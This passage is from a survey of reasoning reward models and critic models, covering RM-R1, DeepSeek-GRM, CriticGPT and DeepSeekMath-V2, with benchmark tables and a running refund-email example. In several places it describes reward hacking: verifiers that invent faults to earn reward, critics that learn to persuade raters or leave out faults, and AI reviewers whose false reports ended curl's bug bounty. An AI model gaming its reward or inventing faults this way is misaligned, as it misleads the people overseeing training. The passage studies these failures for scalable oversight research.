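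Chen and colleagues trained judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The judges first learned to imitate about 8,700 rationales, then went through reinforcement learning on a cleaned subset of 80,000 general preference pairs, plus 8,000 pairs about code and 10,000 about mathematics. To measure what each step contributed, the team added the steps one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on RewardBench. Accuracy was 85.8% before training and 89.5% with reinforcement learning alone. It rose to 90.1% when rubrics were added, 90.8% when the requests were also sorted, and 91.4% when the model also learned to imitate rationales. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained.

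They also trained versions of the same model to output only the verdict. RM-Bench, in the table below, tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors without being swayed by a polished style. RMB covers 49 kinds of realistic request.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, all data | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Copied rationales, then verdicts only | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
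| Copied rationales, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| Verdicts only, 9,000 examples | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Copied rationales only, 9,000 examples | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

Reasoning adds half a point on RewardBench and seven points on RMB, so how much it helps depends heavily on the benchmark. Most of the RMB gain appeared once the judge had learned to imitate 9,000 rationales, before any reinforcement learning.

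In the paper's case study, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge that skipped the copying stage and went straight to reinforcement learning picks answer A because it is relevant and well organized. RM-R1, which did both, writes a rubric that weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It picks B, the answer labelled as better, partly because A lists symptoms that RM-R1 considers atypical. RM-R1 gives the better kind of judgement, and a reader can check it.

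But checking it shows that vision loss, one of the "untypical" symptoms, is a known complication of sickle-cell disease, because the misshapen cells can block blood vessels in the retina. Readers also can't recompute the verdict from the weighted rubric, the way they could with Mu and colleagues' rules, because the prompt asks the judge to assign weights but never to score the answers on each criterion or add up a total.

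### Reward Reasoning Model: reinforcement learning without example rationales

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge trained without example rationales. The team applied the +1/−1 reward directly to Qwen models that already reasoned at length because other developers had trained them on DeepSeek-R1's output. The prompt lists criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, warns against favouring an answer for its length or position, and forbids ties.

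The training set has about 420,000 pairs. For 180,000 of them, a program compared the final answers with known solutions, so the label distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one. For another 80,000, GPT-4o chose the winner, so a "correct verdict" on those pairs means the judge agreed with GPT-4o.

The most useful comparison in the paper is with DirectJudge, which has the same base model and training data but outputs its verdict immediately. On RewardBench the two scored as follows:

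| Category | 32B, verdict only | 32B, reasons first | 7B, verdict only | 7B, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| Hard chat | 85.1% | 81.1% | 69.7% | 70.4% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% | 79.5% | 90.0% |
| Overall | 90.4% | 91.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% |

Nearly all of the gain is in mathematics and code, where a judge can work out the answer and compare. Elsewhere the results are mixed. The larger judge lost four points on hard chat, and the smaller one lost almost five on safety. Reasoning did help the larger judge on PandaLM, which has human labels for more subjective qualities such as clarity, and its score there rose from 76.7% to 78.8%.

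The team also measured how training changed the text by counting judgements that contain words such as "wait" and "alternatively". After training, the share with signs of self-checking rose from 53% to 63%, and the share with signs of switching perspective rose from 34% to 41%. The share with signs of breaking the problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. These are keyword counts, so they measure how often the judge uses such words, not whether it reconsidered anything.

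In one printed example, the user's instruction could mean either multiplication or exponentiation. In its reasoning trace, the judge calls exponentiation more probable and leans towards the first answer, then switches to the second. In the short explanation after the trace, it writes that the second answer "correctly interpreted it as multiplication". Someone who read only that explanation would not know that the decision was close. In another example, the judge finds that neither answer contains the right solution, notes that the prompt doesn't allow it to say so, and picks one.

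### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, scores and a filter

DeepSeek-GRM scores each answer from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two. It reads a prompt with one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, critiques each answer against the principles, and then gives the scores. With several answers, the judge's reward in training is 1 if the labelled best answer gets the highest score with no tie, and −1 otherwise. With a single answer, the reward is 1 only if the score equals the label.

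The principles came out of a small experiment in which Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B to write principles before judging the hard chat problems in RewardBench. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%, while Gemma's rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. When the team kept only the principles that had led GPT-4o to the right scores, GPT-4o reached 77.8% and Gemma 68.0%. These gains may overstate the value of good principles, because the filter relied on the correct labels and some of the kept principles may simply have pointed towards the right answer.

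The trained system gives firmer evidence. It averaged 69.9 over four benchmark measures, against 67.5 for a version that wrote critiques without principles. Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points to a judge that had already learned from filtered judgements and 2.6 points to one that had not, so most of the benefit didn't depend on those judgements.

DeepSeek-GRM's results are almost the reverse of the Reward Reasoning Model's. On benchmark questions with verifiable answers, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, while a scalar model with the same base and compatible training data scored 66.7%, though DeepSeek-GRM made up the difference on RewardBench and RMB. The reversal is probably due to the length of the reasoning and the training, since a critique against a few principles doesn't solve a maths problem, whereas a trace of thousands of tokens can. Liu and colleagues doubted that long reasoning would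 help general-purpose judges, because the much larger DeepSeek-R1 judged poorly on a sample of 300 RewardBench problems. But nobody had trained R1 to judge, and the Reward Reasoning Model's results suggest that such training makes a large difference.

A single DeepSeek-GRM judgement is fairly noisy, so the team samples up to 32 and adds up the scores. They shuffle the answers before each sample so that order effects tend to cancel. Each judgement has its own principles, so for the refund emails, one sample might put the word limit first and the next completeness. The sum then reflects a mixture of rubrics that doesn't appear in any single judgement.

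Some sampled judgements are poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a second model to filter them out. This model, which they call a meta reward model, outputs a single number predicting whether a judgement's verdict is correct. Only the half of the judgements with the highest predictions counts towards the total.

| Judgements sampled | Average score, all counted | Average score, best half counted |
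|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The gain from voting is smaller than the table suggests, because the row for one judgement uses random sampling. When the judge instead writes its most probable judgement, it scores 69.9, and 32 votes add only 1.1 points to that, or 2.9 with the filter. Reinforcement learning did make voting more useful. Eight votes added 1.5 points before it and 2.7 after.

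The filter makes rewards harder to inspect. A model that gives no reasons decides which written reasons count, and because it learned to do so from verdicts alone, it can discard a sound critique that resembles ones that reached wrong verdicts. However, keeping only the judgement that the filter rates highest gives 71.5, slightly better than counting all 32. A developer who accepted a loss of 1.3 points could then trace each reward to one text with one set of principles and one score, but would still not know why the filter chose that text.

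### Which correct rationales to learn from

Two other systems begin by producing many rationales and then choose among those with the right verdict. They use nearly opposite rules.

*Think-RM* had QwQ-32B write ten reasoning traces per comparison and kept the longest correct one. Training on the longest traces gave better accuracy on every benchmark than training on the shortest. Reinforcement learning then shortened the average judgement on RewardBench from 2,267 to 1,423 tokens, while accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.4%. On RM-Bench, it shortened judgements by 44%, with accuracy unchanged at about 75%. RM-R1's judgements also became shorter at first but later grew longer. An outcome-only reward does not consistently favour shorter or longer judgements, so the change in length depends on the judge's starting point.

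Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, look for rationales that reach the right answer "with minimal exploration". Their judge first goes through reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, then writes several rationales for each comparison. The team scores each correct one by multiplying two averages:

$$R^* = \left(\text{mean probability of the rationale's tokens}\right) \times \left(\text{mean probability of the verdict's tokens}\right)$$

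The first factor is called self-consistency and the second validity, but these names overstate what the formula measures. A rationale with an average token probability of 0.9 and a verdict probability of 0.95 scores 0.86, while a more hesitant one, at 0.7 and 0.99, scores 0.69. The first factor is higher for text that the judge finds predictable, so a fluent rationale that repeats a common misconception could do very well on it.

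The gains from this selection are small. Models trained on the selected rationales beat models trained on randomly chosen correct ones by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 points on RewardBench. With about 3,000 test pairs, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of around 0.6 points. The full system averages 83.3% on the three benchmarks in the RM-R1 table, against 81.5% for the best RM-R1 model. Much of that performance comes from its base model, QwQ-32B, which scored 90.4% on RewardBench before the three training stages together raised it to 92.3%.

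The five systems differ mainly in how their text begins, since the reward is nearly the same in all of them:

| System | Source of the first rationales | Reward in reinforcement learning | Form of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | A stronger model that justifies the label | +1 or −1 for the verdict | Rubric or own solution, then A or B |
| Reward Reasoning Model | None | +1 or −1 for the verdict | Free reasoning, then a choice |
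| DeepSeek-GRM | Sampled judgements, some with the label as a hint | 1 if the best answer scores highest, otherwise −1 | Principles, critiques, scores from 1 to 10 |
| Think-RM | Longest correct trace from QwQ-32B | 1 or 0; half credit for the right winner at the wrong strength | Free reasoning, then a choice or a graded preference |
| ReasonGRM | The judge's own correct traces, chosen by probability | 1 or 0, with a final round on hard cases | Free reasoning, then A or B |

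### Training a policy with the judge

All these figures measure how well judges pick the better response, which is only a proxy for how well they train a policy. Two of the groups tested policy training directly, on a small scale.

*Reward Reasoning Model* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions without reference answers. For each question, the policy wrote eight answers, and the judge compared each one with four others chosen at random, making 32 comparisons. The paper converted the results into Elo ratings and used those as rewards. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of general and scientific knowledge, rose steadily during training.

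In a second test, three judges labelled preference data for training another 7-billion-parameter model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model scored 18.3 before training, 55.4 after training on labels from the larger reasoning judge, and 51.9 after training on labels from GPT-4o. The confidence intervals for the last two scores overlap. The team didn't train a policy on DirectJudge's verdicts, so the test doesn't show whether the reasoning made any difference.

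*Think-RM* makes that comparison. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on 3,000 prompts with different sources of reward, then had GPT-4 compare each resulting policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The second column corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

| Source of the reward | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
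| No further training | 24.5% | 31.1% | 2,296 |
| Scalar model | 27.5% | 33.1% | 2,300 |
| Judge trained on short human rationales, four votes | 31.9% | 40.3% | 2,430 |
| Think-RM, choosing a winner | 31.6% | 47.2% | 2,838 |
| Think-RM, graded preference | 31.9% | 42.7% | 2,574 |

Written judgements beat the scalar model. Long reasoning had a higher raw win rate than short rationales, but its answers were also longer, and it did no better once length was taken into account. The team notes that the two kinds of written judge were about equally accurate on this dataset, at roughly 65%, and suspects that the prompts were too easy for long reasoning to matter.

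When Think-RM only chooses a winner, the reward also depends on the length of its reasoning. The reward gap between the two answers is 1 divided by the number of tokens in the rationale, on the theory that a long rationale signals a close call, so a win after 500 tokens counts twice as much as a win after 1,000. This sensibly uses information that the verdict leaves out, but two rationales with the same argument can produce different rewards because one is wordier.

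Liu and colleagues left training policies with DeepSeek-GRM to future work. Chen, Gao and colleagues write that generative reward models are increasingly preferred for deployment, and cite the technical reports on Kimi k1.5 and OpenAI's o1. They don't describe how either developer produced its rewards, so their claim is weak evidence about commercial practice.

### Better verdicts and clearer reasons

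The researchers expected reasoning to improve both accuracy and interpretability. Chen and colleagues point out that judging an answer involves working out what the user cares about, weighing criteria against each other and imagining the consequences of following the advice. A scalar model has to do all this before it outputs a single number, whereas a judge that writes can do it in steps. If those steps produce the verdict, they should also explain it.

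The groups tested the first half of this argument with thousands of labelled comparisons but mostly assumed the second half. The RM-R1 team calls its traces highly interpretable and says that the judge "faithfully" follows its rubrics, but supports this with a case study. *Reward Reasoning Model* credits generative judges in general with "interpretable and faithful feedback" in its introduction, but also acknowledges that they can be biased or hallucinate. The main experiments did not test whether people could predict verdicts from rationales, check a sample of reasons for errors, or alter a rationale to see whether the verdict changed with it.

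Accuracy gains can't settle the question either, because training on rationales may improve a judge even if its verdicts don't depend on the text it writes. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a judge of images and other visual content that was trained first on a limited set of written rationales and then with reinforcement learning. After this training, it outperformed existing reward models on all the visual tasks even when it gave its verdicts without writing any reasoning.

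## Critic models that search for errors

When training rewards only the verdict, a judge can score well even if its reasons are bad. A critic model instead reads an answer and lists specific faults. A person or a second model can then check each fault separately, without having to judge the whole answer.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", evidence that lets a verifier test the claim, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a broken constraint. The critique is valid only if the verifier upholds it within a fixed amount of effort. For refund email A, the claim "this breaks the 80-word limit" has a witness in the count of 110 words, which anyone can confirm in a minute, but "this could be warmer" has no witness.

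Listing faults doesn't rank answers. A critic could correctly report the one fault in each refund email without settling which email is better.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI built an early critic, CriticGPT, to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that they worried models would soon make mistakes too subtle for even experienced raters to notice. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a question and an answer containing code, then quotes passages from the answer and comments on each.

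In one example, a user wants a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the path starts with those characters. CriticGPT points out that a similarly named folder would pass the check, which a reader can confirm by trying "/safedir2". It also criticizes the code for opening files only for reading, a much weaker objection that it presents as equally serious.

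Training such a critic is difficult because raters struggle to tell a correct critique from a plausible one. The team therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing one fault that a good critique should mention. The team trained a scalar reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning, so CriticGPT's readable comments are the product of an opaque reward.

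Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug for reference, and critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

The team compared CriticGPT with human reviewers hired from the contractor pool used in ChatGPT's training. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors, who weren't told who had written each critique, preferred the model's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs, which an earlier rater had caught in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues caution that some people could surely beat the model, and that the human reviewers fell short mostly because they wrote fewer comments.

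CriticGPT could also find faults that people had overlooked. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. The contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases, and did not confirm a serious problem in the rest. Other contractors who rerated flawless answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

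A separate experiment compared the critics with classifiers that output only the probability that someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model that has to name a fault can evidently find some that a model trained only to output a probability misses.

Critics helped much less with competition programming. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a program that passed its tests and one that failed, without running either. Critiques didn't significantly improve their choices, because the critics mostly couldn't find the bugs. The team assumed that catching more bugs leads to better labels and so to a better policy, but didn't train a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help, which would have been expensive.

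### Finding more faults and inventing more

Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. Among the models McAleese and colleagues tested, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

The team therefore made the trade-off adjustable. A search procedure repeatedly forces CriticGPT to quote another passage and comment on it, producing 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the critique $c$ with the highest value of

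$$r(c) + \lambda \, h(c)$$

where $r$ is the scalar reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ sets how much length is worth. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.5 and one with five comments scores 1.0. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.5. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 2.5 to 2.1. A developer who sets $\lambda$ is deciding how many false alarms to accept per real bug, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training.

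Faults that a critic model invents can be hard to dismiss. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes a critique of a short encryption program that makes two specific complaints, that the program imports a library under the wrong name and that it discards a tag that would reveal tampering. The paper notes that at least one comment is invented, without identifying which. Ignoring the tag is a real weakness, so the import complaint is more likely to be the invented one, but a reader would need the library's documentation to confirm this. The paper also acknowledges that raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented faults.

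Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented faults and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than the unaided human ones.

Models newer than GPT-4 still report errors that aren't there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models frequently judge correct code to be faulty, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware designs, reports in its subtitle that reviewers "rarely miss bugs but routinely reject" correct designs. Checking these false alarms takes time. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, permanently closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports confirmed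 as bugs below 5%.

OpenAI has since favoured fewer, more reliable comments in its own code reviewer, which *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents as a check on model-written code. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, according to ZenML's summary of that work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). This rate is a practical measure of whether the faults were worth reporting, but it leaves out bugs the reviewer did not report.

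### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the second check

People filtered out the faults that CriticGPT invented. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do this for mathematical proofs, where there is no final answer to check and a program can't easily tell a valid argument from a persuasive one.

They began with a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The training problems came from a pool of 17,503 contest problems, and mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs. For an expert score $s$ and a verifier score $s'$, the reward was

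$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the text has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

As with the outcome-only judges, nothing here checks the faults themselves. A verifier can report an error that doesn't exist in a bad proof, give it 0, and earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce those grades. It gives 0 if every reported fault is wrong, 0.5 if some are wrong, and 1 if all are real, correctly described and consistent with the score. The new reward multiplies in this grade:

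$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table shows both rewards applied to a proof that the experts scored 0 because of a fatal gap, assuming the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| The verifier reports | Its score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal gap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The fatal gap and an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
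| Only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A real but minor omission, not the gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second check covers only invented faults. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A verifier that overlooks the gap loses reward only through its score, so finding the gap and inventing an error earns the same reward as missing the gap and noticing something minor. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) addresses this by comparing the reported faults with an expert's and counting those the verifier missed. This is a form of training against reference reasons, and it needs expert annotations.

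On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. Measuring only how often its scores matched the experts' would therefore have missed that the verifier was inventing faults less often.

Some of the rise to 0.96 could come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate, because the verifier had just been trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that measured the rise. A new round of expert grading would have settled this. Shao and colleagues call the improvement one of faithfulness, but they checked whether the reported faults are real, which is soundness, and not whether those faults led the verifier to its score.

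The verifier then served as a generative reward model for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess its own proof in the verifier's format, and its reward combined the two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\, R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ is the policy's own score for it. A policy that submits a proof worth 0 and accurately lists its faults earns 0.24, but it earns nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A perfect proof that the policy also rates as perfect earns 1.

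Later in training, the fault lists also replaced human labels. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and the meta-verifier voted several times on each one that reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If no analysis found a legitimate fault, the label was 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and in the last two rounds this process needed no human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well" with expert judgement, but give no figure.

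Outside experts graded the finished proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human scored 90. For each problem, it kept a pool of 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. For every fully solved problem, the proof had passed all 64 analyses without a fault. This is good evidence that a clean record from this verifier is a meaningful sign that a proof is correct, although the paper doesn't report how a system trained without the second check would have done.

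### Critics trained on whether the answer improves

A critique can identify a real fault but do little to help the policy fix it. Other methods therefore reward the critic according to how well the policy revises its answer when given the critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) bases this reward on the probability that the revised answer beats the original.

Rewarding a critic based on the revision that follows its critique can cause problems even when a program can check the answers. In the experiments of *Critique-RL* (2025), rewarding the critic for a correct revision made it too conservative, encouraging the policy to leave its answers unchanged. Rewarding successful corrections instead fixed more wrong answers but didn't stop the policy from changing right answers to wrong ones. A correct revision can also follow a useless critique, so *Weak Critics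 Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards for critics on creative writing and research reports, where no program can check the answer. A language model, gpt-oss-120B, computed all three:

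- **Critique quality** averages six ratings of the critique, including how specific it is and whether it reflects the answer accurately. The rater never sees the revision.
- **Outcome gain** is 1 if the revision is better than the original, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The rater never sees the critique.
- The **joint score**, from 1 to 10, takes in the answer, critique and revision together. It asks whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it and whether that aspect improved.

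In the refund email example, suppose the critic wrongly calls email A's greeting rude, and the policy happens to cut the email to 75 words while rewriting it. Outcome gain then gives full reward to a false complaint. If the critic instead correctly asks for fewer than 80 words and the policy returns 105, critique quality rewards advice that achieved almost nothing. The joint score should be lower in both cases.

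The base policy's answers averaged 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench. The table gives the gain from revising once with each critic's help, and the policy's score after training on revisions that a judge preferred to the originals.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Score after training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Trained on critique quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
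| Trained on outcome gain | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Trained on the joint score | +2.78 | 75.96 |

The joint score did best, but after policy training it led outcome gain by only a third of a point. Updating the critic and the policy in turn raised the final score to 76.72. Control experiments show that the content of the critiques mattered. The policy gained 0.97 points when asked to revise with no critique, and 0.55 when given a critique written for a different answer.

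Three students compared answers to 50 prompts. They preferred the policy trained with the joint-score critic to the one trained with the untrained critic in 35 cases, and the reverse in 7. They didn't compare the three rewards with one another. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored some of the critiques and revisions, it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 78% of the pairs that both models ranked. That shows some stability across judges, though two models can share the same biases.

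Kim and colleagues also found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better but helped a given policy little more. For a martial-arts story, a 32-billion-parameter critic recommended coordinated changes to the symbolism, climax and dialogue, and the policy made only parts of them. An 8-billion-parameter critic recommended adding a rival character and a stronger mentor, and the policy largely did so. The smaller critic's advice was more useful to that policy, but the larger critic may have better identified what was wrong with the story. Training a critic on revisions favors critiques that leave out faults the policy can't fix, so a person reading them to learn why an answer is weak would not see those faults.

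### What a checkable fault adds, and where checking fails

A reader can check a specific complaint, like RM-R1's about vision loss in sickle-cell disease, and may find it false, which is much harder to do with general praise such as "well organized". Shao and colleagues observed that reviewing reported faults is easier than finding them from scratch, which is why their second model is worth training. The reported faults also give people who review saved judgements a place to start.

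A critic's report of no errors is harder to interpret. Suppose a verifier has a 10% chance of spotting a certain error each time it reads a proof. If its readings were independent, the chance of missing the error in all 64 readings would be $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. But a model tends to miss the same errors each time it reads a proof. This is a risk for DeepSeekMath-V2, because a single model both wrote and verified the final proofs.

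Shared mistakes also produce false alarms. In one case in *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a reported security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been told to argue against it. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist. A critic's complaint is much more useful when it comes with a test that can be run than when many models find it convincing.

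*ExecuCritic* (2026) ties a critic's reward to whether programs run correctly. Its developers saw no reward hacking, which they tentatively credit to this link. They note that the method needs a test for every training prompt, so tidying existing code or writing documentation would require a substitute for those tests.

For philosophical and other conceptual arguments, a careful reader usually has to judge the critique. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) instructs raters to score a critique's strength separately from its correctness. A bare complaint that a position "does not justify its claims" should generally get zero for strength. Raters who can't settle whether a point is correct enter their degree of belief that it is. This number reflects their doubt, but a critic trained on it would learn to persuade raters as well as to be right.

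Faults in fiction are even harder to verify. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recounts a 1975 experiment in which the writer Chuck Ross retyped a prize-winning novel by Jerzy Kosinski and submitted it to publishers under a pseudonym. Houghton Mifflin praised the style but rejected the book because "it doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole". The reason is easy to understand, but no test could show whether it was right. Experts can still agree about such work. The same paper cites a 2004 study that found very high agreement among raters on the creativity of teenagers' poems and stories. Such agreement can support a critic's verdict on a story, but it doesn't verify the faults the critic lists, because raters may reach the same score for different reasons.

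## Whether readability comes from the rubric or from the judge's reasoning

A critic chooses which faults to raise, so its report doesn't show whether it considered anything else. A rubric sets the criteria before anyone looks at the answer. A judge that works from a rubric can also give its reasons for marking each criterion met or unmet. Developers can use a rubric without written reasons, or the reverse, but readers need the rubric to see what is being scored and the reasons to see how the judge explains its marks.

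### The refund email, four ways

Suppose the rubric for the refund email has three criteria: the email includes the order number (weight 2), stays under 80 words (weight 1) and is polite (weight 1). For each criterion $j$, the judge gives a probability $p_j$ that the answer meets it. The reward is the weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The table shows what a reader might see with and without the rubric, and with and without written reasons. Answer A is the 110-word email with the order number, and answer B is the 70-word email without it.

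| | Marks only | Marks and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.9 | "A includes the order number, which the shop needs. B is brief, but the customer will have to write again." A wins |
| Rubric | A: order number 0.95, under 80 words 0.30, polite 0.60, total 0.70 | The same marks, each with a sentence such as "Polite: it opens with a demand but ends with thanks" |

Without a rubric or the judge's reasons, a reader can only decide whether A deserves to beat B, or edit an email and have it scored again.

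When a judge gives reasons without a rubric, the reader sees only what the judge wrote about. If the reasons omit a word limit, for example, the reader can't tell whether the judge counted the words and gave the limit no weight or never counted them.

A rubric without written reasons still lets the reader check the word limit. They can count 110 words, see that the right mark is 0, and object to the 0.30. They can also calculate how the marks and weights affect the result. If B's marks are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.80, its total is 0.45, and A leads by 0.25. With equal weights the lead would shrink to 0.03, and correcting A's length mark to 0 would then make B the winner. The reader can work all this out without an explanation from the judge, but they can't tell why the politeness mark is 0.60. It might reflect a curt greeting, a missing "thank you" or the email's length.

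Reasons attached to the criteria address that last problem. A reader can look at the opening line and decide whether it is a demand, but can't tell from the text whether that line actually lowered the mark, which is a question of faithfulness.

### Who writes the rubric

A rubric is only as informative as its criteria, which depend a good deal on who wrote them and when.

People can write very specific rubrics, as Mu and colleagues did with their safety rules. For *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions and had legal annotators write a rubric for each question. One question asks what a government bureau should do about a company that hasn't paid a 70,000-yuan fine. The rubric requires the answer to state that the surcharge is 3% of the fine per day and can't exceed the fine itself. The losing answer mentions a surcharge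 "at a rate not exceeding a specified proportion". A reader who sees only "not met" next to that criterion can tell what the answer got wrong without a written explanation from the judge.

A model can also write the rubric before training starts. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to do this for creative and professional writing tasks. For each request, the model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges them into five to eight, and describes what an answer at each score level looks like. The rubric stays fixed for that request, and the policy sees it before writing. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 0.097 higher on WritingBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained with rubrics written in a single step.

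Someone could read and correct these rubrics before training, but part of the weighting is easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues add up the points for all criteria and divide by the maximum. Each criterion has five to eight levels worth two points each, so a criterion that the model happened to describe in eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one it described in five.

The judge can also write the rubric as part of its judgement, as RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM do. Such a rubric is easy to read, but RM-R1 writes its criteria with both answers in its input, so it can choose criteria that favour the answer it prefers. The criteria can also change from sample to sample, as DeepSeek-GRM's do, so a reader can't compare scores across samples criterion by criterion.

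Rubrics that judges write for themselves didn't reliably help on the legal questions either. Huang and colleagues asked several models to write a brief rubric before comparing two answers. They also tested the same models with a reference answer in the prompt:

| Judge | Neither | Writes its own rubric | Sees a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
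| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7% | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 75.9% | 79.3% |

Apart from Kimi-K2.5's drop, which the paper doesn't explain, the changes from a self-written rubric are about as large as sampling noise. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models' rubrics stay generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness, while the human rubrics name the legal points at issue. That is plausible, but the team used the human rubrics only to label the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good rubric would help the judges. The gain from reference answers is probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators built the labelling rubrics partly from those references.

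Even a specific rubric can leave something out, and a reader who sees only the rubric won't notice. In the probe study described next, the researchers had GPT-4o condense existing rubrics into six criteria each. They checked 50 of the condensed rubrics and found that three had lost part of the original intent. One of these was for a request to build a browser game in the style of Rocket League. It covered dependencies, structure and usability but no longer required the game's core mechanics.

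### A score per criterion and no text

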